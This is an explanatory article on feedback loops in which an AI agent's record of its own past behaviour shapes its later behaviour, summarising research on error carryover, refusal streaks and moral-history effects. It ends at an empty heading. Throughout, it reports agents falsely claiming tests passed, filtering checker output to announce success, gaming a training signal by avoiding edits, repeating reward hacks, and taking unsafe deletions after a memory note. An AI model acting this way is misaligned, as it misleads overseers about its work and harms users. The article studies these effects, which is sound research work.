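# Self-reinforcing loops when an AI system's record of its own behaviour shapes what it does next

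## What is a behaviour record, and how does it feed back into an AI system?

A behaviour record is the information an AI system keeps about its own past behaviour. It can include raw logs, summaries, scores, lessons from earlier mistakes or a description of the system's habits. Many AI systems now read such a record before they act, and what they do next goes into the record, which creates a record loop. The system's behaviour might settle at some level or swing between extremes, or a chance pattern from the first few days might become permanent.

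The core of these systems is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The context, which is all the text the model is given when it writes, does vary. An agent is a language model with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Because a context has limited room and normally starts out empty, designers add external memory, which consists of files or databases from which software copies text back into the context.

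### Why designers feed the record back

Retraining a model takes a lot of computing time and training examples, while adding a paragraph to its context takes almost none. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) took the second approach, letting agents learn from failure without changing their weights. After a failed attempt, the agent wrote a short note on what had gone wrong and read it before trying again. Over repeated trials, the agent with notes completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator, while the same agent without notes stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. *ReasoningBank* (2025) describes a later system that distils reusable strategies from an agent's successes as well as its failures.

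Designers also want continuity. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant with no memory that, on Monday, retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. An agent also needs a record of what it has already done to continue sensibly with a job that outlasts a single context. When a conversation approaches the size limit, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has the model summarise it and continues from the summary, which Anthropic calls compaction.

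Some designers also want the agent to correct itself. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions for patterns such as recurring mistakes and reorganises its memory accordingly. The company reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests run by one customer, Harvey, which uses the agents for legal work. A customer's figure in a product announcement is weak evidence of the size of the benefit, but it does show that the feature is meant to help agents complete more of their tasks.

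### The loop, step by step

Suppose a coding agent sometimes reports that its code passed tests (small programs that check whether code does what it should) when it never ran them. Before each batch of work, it reads a summary of how often it did this. Let x be that rate.

This habit is a narrow example of a common one, in which coding agents misreport their work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 work reports from real sessions with developers and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or failed to support. In many of these cases, the agent had done real work. One agent filtered a code checker's output down to the line confirming that the checker had run, then announced "All clean". A later check found a formatting error.

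It seems to be rarer for an agent to claim that tests passed when it ran none. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, counted runs in which an agent did this, carried out a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these in five of eighteen runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the fourteen configurations never did. The samples are small, but x is probably at or near zero for many agents and well above zero for a few.

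The loop starts when the agent takes a job, edits some files, runs or skips the tests, and writes a closing report. The software around the model logs all this without interpretation as a raw trajectory, the stored sequence of actions, observations and outcomes. If the agent skipped the tests but reported that they passed, the trajectory will contain that claim and no test command.

A person or program then has to detect the mismatch. The grader can be a fixed script, a second model, or the same model reviewing its own work. Shinn and colleagues tried several kinds, including a crude rule that sent the agent back to reflect if it kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than thirty actions. In Anthropic's managed agents, a separate grader works in its own context, so the agent's reasoning does not influence it.

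Grading errors matter because the agent reads the recorded rate, which may differ from the true one. When Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a plain one-sentence instruction to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.71% of them, and about a fifth of the claims it flagged were faithful. Counting its flags would therefore give roughly three quarters of the true number. A detector they built on the same model, which checks for known types of false claim, caught 86.98%.

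A script or a model infers an abstraction from the trajectories and grades, which can be a rule, lesson or summary. Here it is a single sentence, such as "In 12 of the last 40 jobs, the agent reported that tests had passed when it had not run them", which puts x at 30%. Condensing the record this way can itself change what the agent does later.

Retrieval brings the summary back into the context. A memory usually holds more than the context has room for, so the software selects which parts to load. The agent of Shinn and colleagues typically keeps only its last one to three notes. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines, or 25 kilobytes, of the agent's own note index at the start of every conversation, according to Anthropic's documentation. In the running example, the software doesn't have to select, and the agent reads the summary sentence before every batch. It then does new jobs, which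 supply the next count.

Not every system goes through all these stages. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025), a large survey of the field, describes some designs that simply accumulate raw observations and others that use elaborate methods to extract reusable patterns. It also describes some that read their memory only once, at the start of a task.

### The loop as two equations

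Du writes the loop as a pair of equations. With the notation slightly simplified, they are:

aₜ = π(qₜ, R(Mₜ, qₜ))

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, qₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

The action equation describes how the agent uses a task qₜ and a memory Mₜ to choose what to do at step t. The retrieval rule R selects the part of the memory relevant to the task, and the model π turns the task and the retrieved text into an action aₜ. In the memory equation, oₜ is the environment's response, such as an error message, and rₜ is the grade. The update rule U combines these with the old memory to produce the new one, Mₜ₊₁. U covers logging and summarising, and in many systems also merging and deleting entries.

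The equations form a feedback loop because the action aₜ enters the memory equation, and the resulting memory enters the action equation at the next step. Du points out that this makes memory fragile as well as useful, since one bad entry can affect many later steps. The model π has no time index because its weights stay the same, so all change in behaviour comes from the tasks, the memory and chance.

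Errors can travel round this loop by more than one route. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) separates the raw trajectories in M from the abstractions and follows a mistaken rule through both. The agent acts on the rule, the system stores the resulting trajectory, and a later summary of that trajectory may produce the same rule again. Deleting the original rule does not remove the trajectories it shaped. The paper reports associations between earlier and later abstractions that fit this account, but these do not establish that one produced the other.

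Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, replaced an agent's cautious self-description with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, let the agent accumulate notes under the new description, and then restored the old text. A judge model scored how decisive the agent's answers were. The untouched agent scored 2.0, the agent with the new description and notes scored 7.0, and the agent with the old description restored but the notes still in place scored 5.4, so about two thirds of the shift remained. The experiment used only one model and five evaluation tasks, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't reliably measure its size. Still, it suggests that correcting the most visible part of a record may leave much of the record's influence in place.

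The coding agent's feedback loop uses only one number, a rate. The agent reads the rate, works through a batch, and produces a new rate.

### Three time scales

The quickest record loop runs inside a single conversation. Everything the model has written stays in its context until compaction, so the record is verbatim and needs no retrieval step. Carryover is the change in a model's next output caused by seeing its own earlier output. If the coding agent says in its third reply that the tests passed without having run them, that reply is still in its context when it writes the fourth.

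A slower loop runs between sessions, through notes. Claude Code starts each session with a fresh context, then loads notes the model wrote for itself in earlier sessions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works similarly. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Memories*, Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, turns it into memory files in the background, and adds existing memories to future sessions if the user has switched the feature on.

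Feedback is slowest when developers use the logs to retrain the weights, but even this can be fast. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into a training signal and releases an updated model as often as every five hours. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the signal did not penalise it for code it had not written. Its rate of editing fell until the team changed the signal.

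Conversations and notes are the main subject here. In both, the model's weights stay fixed and anyone with access can read the record, which makes the loop easier to study and alter.

Cheating can carry over more strongly through a conversation than through written notes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports experiments in which agents saw a record containing an accepted cheat, then received a new problem with an empty record. Within one conversation, 70% of them cheated again on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

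Notes can also have a stronger effect. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent to go ahead with one deletion without checking, and the agent saves a note that this user does not want to confirm actions in general. Across a set of such examples, agents with this kind of note took an unsafe action in a later high-stakes task in all ten runs, and agents without it never did. These cases are illustrative, so they show that a note can have this effect but not how often it does. The effect is probably stronger here than in the cheating experiment because the deletion note amounts to a standing instruction, whereas notes on a solved problem may include little about how the agent solved it.

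### What one summary can do to the agent

If the coding agent reads that x is 30%, it might keep skipping tests, because a language model continues text in keeping with what comes before, and here the text describes an agent that skips tests. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a similar effect in six small models. All six became more likely to write a failed command again when the command and its error message were in the context. When the models wrote their most likely output, they reproduced the failed command exactly on 19% of items, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the text of the command itself. A percentage gives the model nothing so specific to copy, so the effect of a summary could well be weaker.

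The agent might instead take the figure as a warning, run the tests, and bring x down. Records can also correct behaviour in this way. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), agents kept a lesson from each mistake they repaired. Of those repairs, 76.9% still held when the agent faced the task a second time, and 67.3% a third time. For agents that only retried, the rates were 52.4% and 42.9%.

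The agent might also overcorrect. After reading that x is 30%, it runs the full test suite after even trivial edits and almost never claims a pass without running the tests. The next summary puts x at 1%. With nothing in its context prompting special care, the agent goes back to saving time, and x returns to 30% or higher.

### Terms for what the loop does

Feedback strength, written b, is how much the next rate changes per unit change in the recorded rate. For example, two copies of the coding agent have the same jobs to do, but one reads a recorded rate of 20% and the other reads 30%. If the second copy then skips the tests 5 percentage points more often than the first, b is 5 divided by 10, or 0.5. If it skips them 5 points less often, b is −0.5. The summary reinforces the habit when b is positive, corrects it when b is negative, and has no effect when b is zero. The value of b can vary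 with the recorded rate, since a rise from 2% to 12% may prompt a stronger correction than a rise from 40% to 50%.

A fixed point is a rate that reproduces itself when recorded and read back. If the agent reads 20% and then skips the tests in 20% of its jobs, the next summary will also show 20%, and nothing pushes the rate up or down. A loop can have several fixed points, and a fixed point can be a bad rate. Actual counts will also vary by chance. An agent with a true rate of 20% will skip the tests in about 8 jobs out of 40, but anything from 5 to 11 would be unremarkable.

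Convergence means the rate approaches a fixed point and stays near it. If each summary covers only the latest batch, the successive rates might be 40%, 30%, 25%, 22.5% and so on towards 20%. The theory of performative prediction, which is about predictions that change what they predict, includes the question of how weak the feedback must be to guarantee convergence.

Lock-in happens when chance early behaviour determines long-run behaviour. For example, the two copies might start with ten jobs each, and by luck the first skips the tests four times and the second never does. The loop has locked in if, a thousand jobs later, the first copy skips the tests on 50% of jobs and the second on almost none, despite having the same weights and doing the same kind of work. Both rates may be steady by then.

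Oscillation is repeated overshooting, so that behaviour alternates instead of settling. An agent whose successive summaries show 40%, 5%, 38% and 6% is oscillating. A sequence of 40%, 10%, 25% and 17.5% also alternates above and below 20%, but each jump is half the size of the last, so that loop is converging.

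## Do language models repeat the mistakes they see in their own past output?

Most models make more errors when researchers plant errors in their history and leave everything else unchanged. The size of the effect varies widely. Some thinking models, which write out their working before they answer, show almost no effect on simple sums, while another loses about two thirds of its accuracy on competition maths.

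The experiments below stay within one conversation, so they test only how the context affects the next output, which is one step of the record loop.

### Planting errors in a long conversation

An agent can fail on long jobs even if its earlier mistakes don't make later ones more likely. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and no step affects another, its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half at about 69 steps. If earlier mistakes do make later ones more likely, accuracy per step should fall as the job goes on. But it could also fall because language models tend to do worse as their context gets longer, whatever it contains.

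In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the two causes with a very easy task. The model sees a dictionary that pairs a hundred common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the user names one word, and the model adds its number to a running total and writes only the new total. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right every time, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

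A turn counts as correct if the total changes by the right amount, even if the total was already wrong. An early mistake therefore doesn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

The researchers then replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no errors, any drop in accuracy since the first turn must come from the history's length. Raising the share of errors doesn't change the length, so any further drop must come from the errors.

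Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even after a history with no errors, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop self-conditioning. In the terms used here, it is carryover with a positive b. However, a model might react differently to the kinds of errors it makes itself than to planted ones.

Larger models were more accurate over many turns, but they did not cope better with earlier errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion weights, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, yet their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in that history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models tend to continue a text in keeping with what came before. The same tendency lets a model learn a new task from a few examples, which larger models do better.

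To see whether this matters outside a toy task, the researchers read failed runs from three agent tests. They judged that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. In one case, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures are weak evidence about causes, because an agent may also repeat itself when it has no better idea.

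### What thinking changed

With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models no longer self-conditioned. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results and may weaken their tendency to simply continue the text. The software also removed the working from earlier turns, so each turn's thinking started afresh. The researchers read the working and found that it did not refer to earlier answers. A model that adds up all the words again does not use its earlier totals, so errors in them can't affect the new one.

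Gemma 3 models prompted to reason step by step still got worse as the errors in their history increased. Telling models to recheck their previous total at every turn helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text filled its context sooner and its accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from rechecking, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while doing it.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* has softened its claim about how thinking affects self-conditioning. It stated in an early abstract that thinking models "do not self-condition", then in the abstract on the NeurIPS website that they "self-condition less", and in the abstract of the latest version, from March 2026, that thinking mitigates the effect. The body of that version still has a heading that thinking fixes it. The milder wording is safer, because the result comes from one family of models on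 one task that a model can redo from scratch. On harder problems, thinking models do pick up errors from their context.

### Wrong drafts of hard problems

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 thinking models on eight tasks covering competition maths, science, general knowledge, code and a number puzzle. The models attempted each problem from scratch, then again with one or two wrong solutions in the context and an instruction to check them before answering. Each model made sixteen attempts per problem in each condition. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when the wrong solutions were included, with large differences between models. The table gives the percentage of correct attempts on 21 problems from one contest, HMMT 2025.

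| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 |

Performance dropped least in the strongest models. Those models date from 2025, so the best current ones may lose even less. The study also used only problems that strong open models solve inconsistently, and a wrong draft would probably do less damage on easier ones.

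The wrong drafts came from the three best open models on each task, which often did not include the model under test. The table therefore shows the effect of errors in the context, regardless of which model made them. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, answered a problem, then repeatedly read and revised its own answer, with no summary in between. Its accuracy gradually declined as this loop continued. When it instead made independent attempts and took the most common answer, accuracy rose steadily.

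Cheng and colleagues studied what models pick up from a wrong draft using the Game of 24, a puzzle in which players combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. Each solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the branching points. The number of edits needed to turn one tree into another measures how different two solutions are. When models had a wrong draft in the context, their solutions were closer to it than those they wrote from scratch. They seem to reuse some of the draft's steps as well as parts of its answer. This fits the earlier finding in small models that the text of a failed command causes most of the harm.

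Even when the prompt included a warning that the draft was wrong and should not be copied, accuracy still fell well below the from-scratch level on every task except the general-knowledge one. In attempts where a model had correctly judged for itself that the draft was wrong, the Nemotron models recovered and sometimes did better than from scratch, while GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal level. This comparison favours the models because it excludes every attempt in which the checking failed. For the coding agent, these results suggest that adding "this claim was false" under a false test report may not be enough while the report stays in the context.

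Training helped in part. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again from scratch after rejecting a draft, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 contest when given one wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%. This was still below the 51.9% it scored without a draft before the training. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts, which normally improve a model's answers a good deal. When b is positive, good work carries over into later answers as well as bad, and it may be hard to weaken one effect without weakening the other.

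### Taking the model's replies out

Another way to measure carryover is to delete the model's past output and see what changes. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, took 350 real conversations between people and chatbots and had four models answer each user message after the first. In one condition the model saw the whole conversation, and in another it saw all the user's messages but only a short placeholder for each earlier reply. GPT-5 then compared the answers.

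In the main test, removing the replies lowered quality modestly, but those replies came from the original chat logs, so other models had written most or all of them. When the test used each model's own earlier replies, two of the four models, GPT-OSS-20B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, did better without them, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 did better with them. A model's past output is useful when a user asks about something in it, but 36.4% of the later messages needed no history, and for those an old reply can only distract.

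One user asked a model for code that grouped data with a method called UMAP, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model wrote correct code when its earlier reply was removed, but with that reply in view it carried over a setting from the UMAP code and introduced a bug. A judge model found faults of this general kind in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%), across 59 of 150 conversations.

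To test whether length caused the faults, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with encyclopedia passages or random code of the same length and regenerated the faulty replies. Every fault disappeared in the 96 cases they tested, which covered the three most common kinds of fault. This result isn't decisive, because a fault that appears once may not reappear even with the same history, so some would have disappeared anyway. The judge was also looking for material carried over from earlier replies, and random encyclopedia text contains little that a reply would carry over.

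Their maths test is easier to interpret because its questions have known right answers. The user reveals each of 103 word problems a piece at a time, which makes models much less accurate than when they see the whole problem at once. Removing the model's earlier replies restored part of the lost accuracy. In some of the cases this corrected, the model had originally invented a missing detail early on and then built on it even after the user supplied the real one.

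### Habits as a two-state chain

Carryover could also affect habits that are not mistakes, such as refusing requests. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied refusal, sycophancy (giving way to the user's opinion, right or wrong) and hallucination (here, any factually wrong answer). They used two sets of questions for each behaviour and three open models. For each pairing of model and question set, they ran 100 conversations in which each question resembled the one before. Software marked whether each answer showed the behaviour, mostly by looking for set phrases, and a manual check found that 6.5% of the marks were wrong.

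They described the results as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. The chain has two states, behaviour present (+) and behaviour absent (−). Write P(+|−) for the probability that the behaviour appears just after a turn without it, and likewise for the other pairs. The four probabilities form a two-by-two table, the transition matrix, and the sum of its diagonal is the trace:

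trace = P(+|+) + P(−|−)

If the previous turn makes no difference, the behaviour has the same probability p after either state. Then P(+|+) is p, P(−|−) is 1 − p, and the trace is exactly 1, however common the behaviour may be. More generally, because P(−|−) equals 1 − P(+|−),

trace − 1 = P(+|+) − P(+|−)

The right-hand side is how much more likely the behaviour is after a turn that showed it than after one that did not. If the earlier answer causes this difference, the difference equals b for a record one turn long. A trace above 1 means the behaviour comes in streaks, and a trace below 1 means it tends to alternate.

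Across the three models, the traces averaged 1.57 and 1.59 for refusal, 1.33 and 1.14 for sycophancy, and 1.13 and 1.12 for hallucination. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers did not test on refusal, had traces between 0.99 and 1.40.

If + is a wrong answer and − a right one, the trace, P(+|+) + P(−|−), is a better guide to whether errors reinforce each other than P(+|+) alone, because it also reflects how often wrong answers follow right ones. On one set of factual questions, a wrong answer followed a wrong answer 74% of the time, which Simhi and colleagues read as hallucinations reinforcing each other. But a wrong answer also followed a right one 62% of the time, so most of the 74% reflects how hard the questions were.

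### How fast the chain forgets

The averages for one of the refusal sets, SORRY-Bench, give this transition matrix:

| | Next turn: refuses | Next turn: answers |
|---|---|---|
| This turn: refuses | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| This turn: answers | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The trace is 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. Suppose one conversation starts with a refusal and another with an answer. On the next turn, the probabilities of refusing are 0.90 and 0.33, a gap of 57 percentage points. For the turn after that, add up the two ways of arriving at a refusal:

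- After a refusal at the start: 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.33 = 0.843
- After an answer at the start: 0.33 × 0.90 + 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.518

After two turns, the gap is about 32 points (0.57 × 0.57). Each further turn multiplies it by 0.57, so it is about 19 points after three turns, 6 after five and less than half a point after ten. Both conversations approach the chain's fixed point, a refusal rate of 0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 0.10), or about 77%. For hallucination, with a trace of about 1.12, the gap would be 12 points after one turn and between 1 and 2 after two.

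On these figures, a chance refusal at the start causes a streak of refusals but doesn't lock the model into refusing. This is partly a result of describing the conversation as a two-state chain, since the influence of the starting state fades in any such chain where both kinds of switch are possible and neither is certain. In real conversations, the influence of earlier turns lasts somewhat longer. Simhi and colleagues found that the states two and three turns back also helped to predict the next one, though much less than the latest state did.

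### Similar questions can look like carryover

The trace can be high even when a model's earlier answers don't influence its later ones. For example, a model with no memory might refuse 90% of questions about weapons and 10% of questions about cookery. If half of its conversations are entirely about weapons and half entirely about cookery, nine in ten of its refusals happen in weapons conversations, so the probability that a refusal is followed by another is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. By the same calculation, P(−|−) is also 0.82. The trace is therefore 1.64, which is higher than any of the averages above.

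Simhi and colleagues ordered their questions so that similar ones were next to each other, which makes this problem more likely. They also ran two variations relevant to it. In one, they shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing. In the other, which used only Llama-3.1-8B, they compared the model's answers to the same question after a turn that showed the behaviour and after one that did not.

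| Behaviour and question set | Trace, similar neighbours | Trace, shuffled | Trace, same question (Llama only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user doubts a right answer | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user insists on a wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
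| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

Shuffling the questions reduced the average trace from 1.31 to 1.06. The researchers interpret this as carryover fading when the topic changes. They may be right, but shuffling also removes the similarity between neighbouring questions, so the same drop would appear if there had been little carryover to begin with. The small remaining excess of 0.06 over 1 is harder to attribute to similar questions.

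Comparing answers to the same question controls for differences in the question, and most of the traces in that column are well below those for similar neighbours. But the two cases still differ in more than the model's answer. A refusal usually follows a more alarming request, which also stays in the context and could make the model more cautious whether or not the model had refused it. The paper says that its work does not establish causation.

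To rule this out, an experiment has to change the model's past output while keeping the questions and the user's words the same. Sinha and colleagues did this with their planted totals. Cheng and colleagues posed the same problem with and without a wrong draft, and Huang and colleagues, in their maths test, kept the user's messages and removed only the model's replies. The causal evidence is therefore good for mistakes in sums and problem-solving, but there is much less of it for refusal and sycophancy. A direct test for refusal would replace a refusal in the history with a helpful answer to the same request, then ask the same next question.

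### The angle between two states

Simhi and colleagues also looked for carryover inside the models. For each word it processes, a model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which defines an arrow in a space of many dimensions. The researchers took the hidden state at the start of each answer, from a layer 85% of the way through the model. They averaged these arrows separately for turns with and without the behaviour, then measured the angle between the two averages.

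The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for hallucination. Across the 18 pairings of model and question set, wider angles went with higher traces, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly). The researchers also measured how far the hidden state turned when a model switched from one state to the other. On average it turned only about 77% of the angle, as if part of the old state remained. They describe the model as caught in a "geometric trap".

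Their shuffled conversations are evidence against that description. The angles there were much the same as before, but the traces fell nearly to 1, so a wide angle is not enough to hold a model in a state. The angle more likely measures how different refusing is from answering inside the model, and that difference could be large without any carryover. Much of the correlation also comes from differences between the three behaviours, since the 18 points cluster by behaviour, with refusal high on both measures and hallucination low on both.

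## Does a record of good or bad conduct change later conduct?

A coding agent that reports tests it never ran is misbehaving, rather than making an error like getting a sum wrong, because it could have run the tests or admitted that it hadn't. Models can also pick up bad conduct from a record, and in most of the experiments below, a bad record makes bad conduct more likely. The effect ranges from almost nothing in some recent models to near-certain copying in others, and depends heavily on the instructions.

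### Consistency, licensing and compensation

If b is positive, an early streak of good or bad conduct could keep itself going. A negative b counteracts such streaks, but if the effect is strong enough, conduct can swing between extremes.

Psychologists use three terms for how past conduct can affect later conduct. Consistency means that a deed makes similar deeds more likely. Licensing means that people feel freer to do something bad after doing something good, such as cheating a little in the afternoon after giving to charity in the morning. Compensation means that people do something good to make up for something bad they did.

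| What the record shows | Better conduct next | Worse conduct next |
|---|---|---|
| A good deed | Consistency | Licensing |
| A bad deed | Compensation | Consistency |

Consistency makes b positive, while licensing and compensation make it negative. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) pooled the experiments on people and found that each effect appeared only in certain kinds of study, and that bad deeds did not reliably lead to more bad deeds.

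If a model behaves better after a good record than after a bad one, the good record may have improved its conduct, or the bad one may have worsened it. Separating these effects requires a neutral record as well.

### One deed in a character's past

In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) gave models a one-line record of past conduct and a choice. In one example, the model plays Alex, whose utility company has credited €30 to the account by mistake. Alex can return all of it, half of it or nothing. The prompt lists one thing Alex did last week. In the neutral version this is "having an opinion", and in the other two it is an act that human raters had judged good or bad.

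The researchers paired sets of three histories (good, bad and neutral) with decisions like this one, making 360 pairs. They tested eight open models with 1 to 9 billion weights and recorded the probability each model gave to each option, which reveals shifts too small to change its answer. The table shows how many percentage points the history moved the probability of the best option on the 120 pairs kept for the final test.

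| Model | Good rather than neutral | Bad rather than neutral | Good rather than bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +9.7 | −5.6 | +15.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.2 | −2.2 | +5.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.3 | −1.9 | +5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.1 | −1.0 | +5.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.8 | −0.5 | +4.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.9 | −1.5 | +2.4 |
| Ministral 8B | +1.8 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Good histories moved the choice more than bad ones in every model except OLMo 2 7B. Five of the eight shifts after good histories were statistically distinguishable from zero, but none of the shifts after bad histories were. The largest gap between good and bad histories was 15.4 points, in Gemma 2 9B, with a plausible range of about 7 to 25. If one good deed counts as a record of 100% good conduct and one bad deed as 0%, b is about 0.15 in that model and about 0.05 or less in the others.

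After a bad history, Ministral 8B became slightly more likely to choose the best option, as compensation would predict, but the plausible range for that shift includes zero. OLMo 2 1B shifted negligibly in the same direction.

Real records hold more than one entry, so La Cava and Tagarelli also tested prompts containing three deeds. In five models, the best option became steadily more likely as good deeds replaced neutral ones. Extra bad deeds usually made little difference. Only Llama 3.2 3B became steadily less likely to choose the best option as bad deeds accumulated. Ministral 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B moved towards the best option, a second hint of compensation for bad deeds, though Qwen's shift barely shows in the probabilities.

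These histories describe a named character whom the model plays for a single decision, not anything the model itself did. Giving the good deed to a different character weakened its effect in four models, but three models still chose differently than after a neutral history. Only two of the eight models showed a clearly larger effect from good deeds than from pleasant events with no moral content. Some of the shift may therefore come from the general tone of the prompt, in which case a drier log of the same conduct would have less effect.

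La Cava and Tagarelli also found a pattern in the models' hidden states that ranked the good history above the neutral one in 71% to 93% of test pairs, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. Adding this pattern while a model was reading a neutral history raised the probability of the best option by up to 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the probability by up to 16. The written histories hardly changed the choices of OLMo 2 7B, but the pattern was present in that model too, so a model can evidently take in a record of past conduct and make little use of it.

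### A model's own first answer

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) tested whether a model's earlier answer changes its next one. He wrote six yes/no questions about each of 120 subjects. A conversation might ask whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong wrote the first answer into the model's turn himself, as "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other, and measured how the model answered the second question. The versions differ only in that word, so any difference in the second answer must come from it. Most of the evidence on refusal lacks this control.

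Changing the inserted answer to the first question shifted the probability of a "Yes" to the second in all 22 open models. The average shift was 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of them and 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model. The direction of the shift varied much more between models. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely for every pair of questions, while in one later model from the same family it did so for only 12% of pairs.

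Training accounts for part of this difference. Armstrong compared three models with versions of them further trained to follow instructions. A first "Yes" made a second more likely in 63%, 74% and 93% of pairs before that training, and in 44%, 52% and 48% afterwards. The role a model was told to take also mattered. The model with the 12% figure had been told to answer as an adult taking a survey, and its figure was 81% when it was told to answer as a helpful assistant.

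A negative shift here may reflect consistency rather than compensation. Someone who has just called chess a sport may be less willing to call it mainly a hobby, so a "No" after a "Yes" can be consistent. The questions also ask for opinions, so they don't test conduct. The finding that does carry over to conduct is that the same earlier output can push the next one in opposite directions, depending on the model and its instructions. Armstrong traced most of the effect in each model to a single pattern in the hidden state, and removing it left at most 17% of the shift. The direction of the shift depended mainly on how the model used that pattern when answering the second question.

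### When the instructions ask for consistency

Designers of agents often want steady behaviour and may ask for it. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested the effect of such a request when the record is bad. In each scenario, 17 models from several companies read a short history of harmful actions, then chose between safe and harmful next steps. One version gave neutral instructions, and the other also asked the model to stay consistent with the history.

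With neutral instructions, the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI almost always chose a safe step despite a history of harmful actions. When asked to be consistent with that history, the same models usually chose a harmful step, and sometimes went further than continuing the earlier behaviour. Most of the two companies' smaller models changed much less. The request had little effect when the history showed safe actions, so the harm came from the combination of the request and a bad record.

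A model that continues a harmful course when told to be consistent may be following the instruction, with no tendency of its own to repeat what it reads. The instruction can still create a loop, because it makes the model follow a record it would otherwise have ignored. For example, a coding agent that reads that it often skips its tests might run them anyway, but skip them if it is also prompted to keep to its usual way of working.

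Several models from other companies often chose harmful steps even with neutral instructions. It isn't clear that the history caused this, because Rodríguez Salgado tested safe histories only when he also asked for consistency. He also wrote the histories by hand, switched thinking off where he could, and asked for only one decision per scenario.

### Records of cheating

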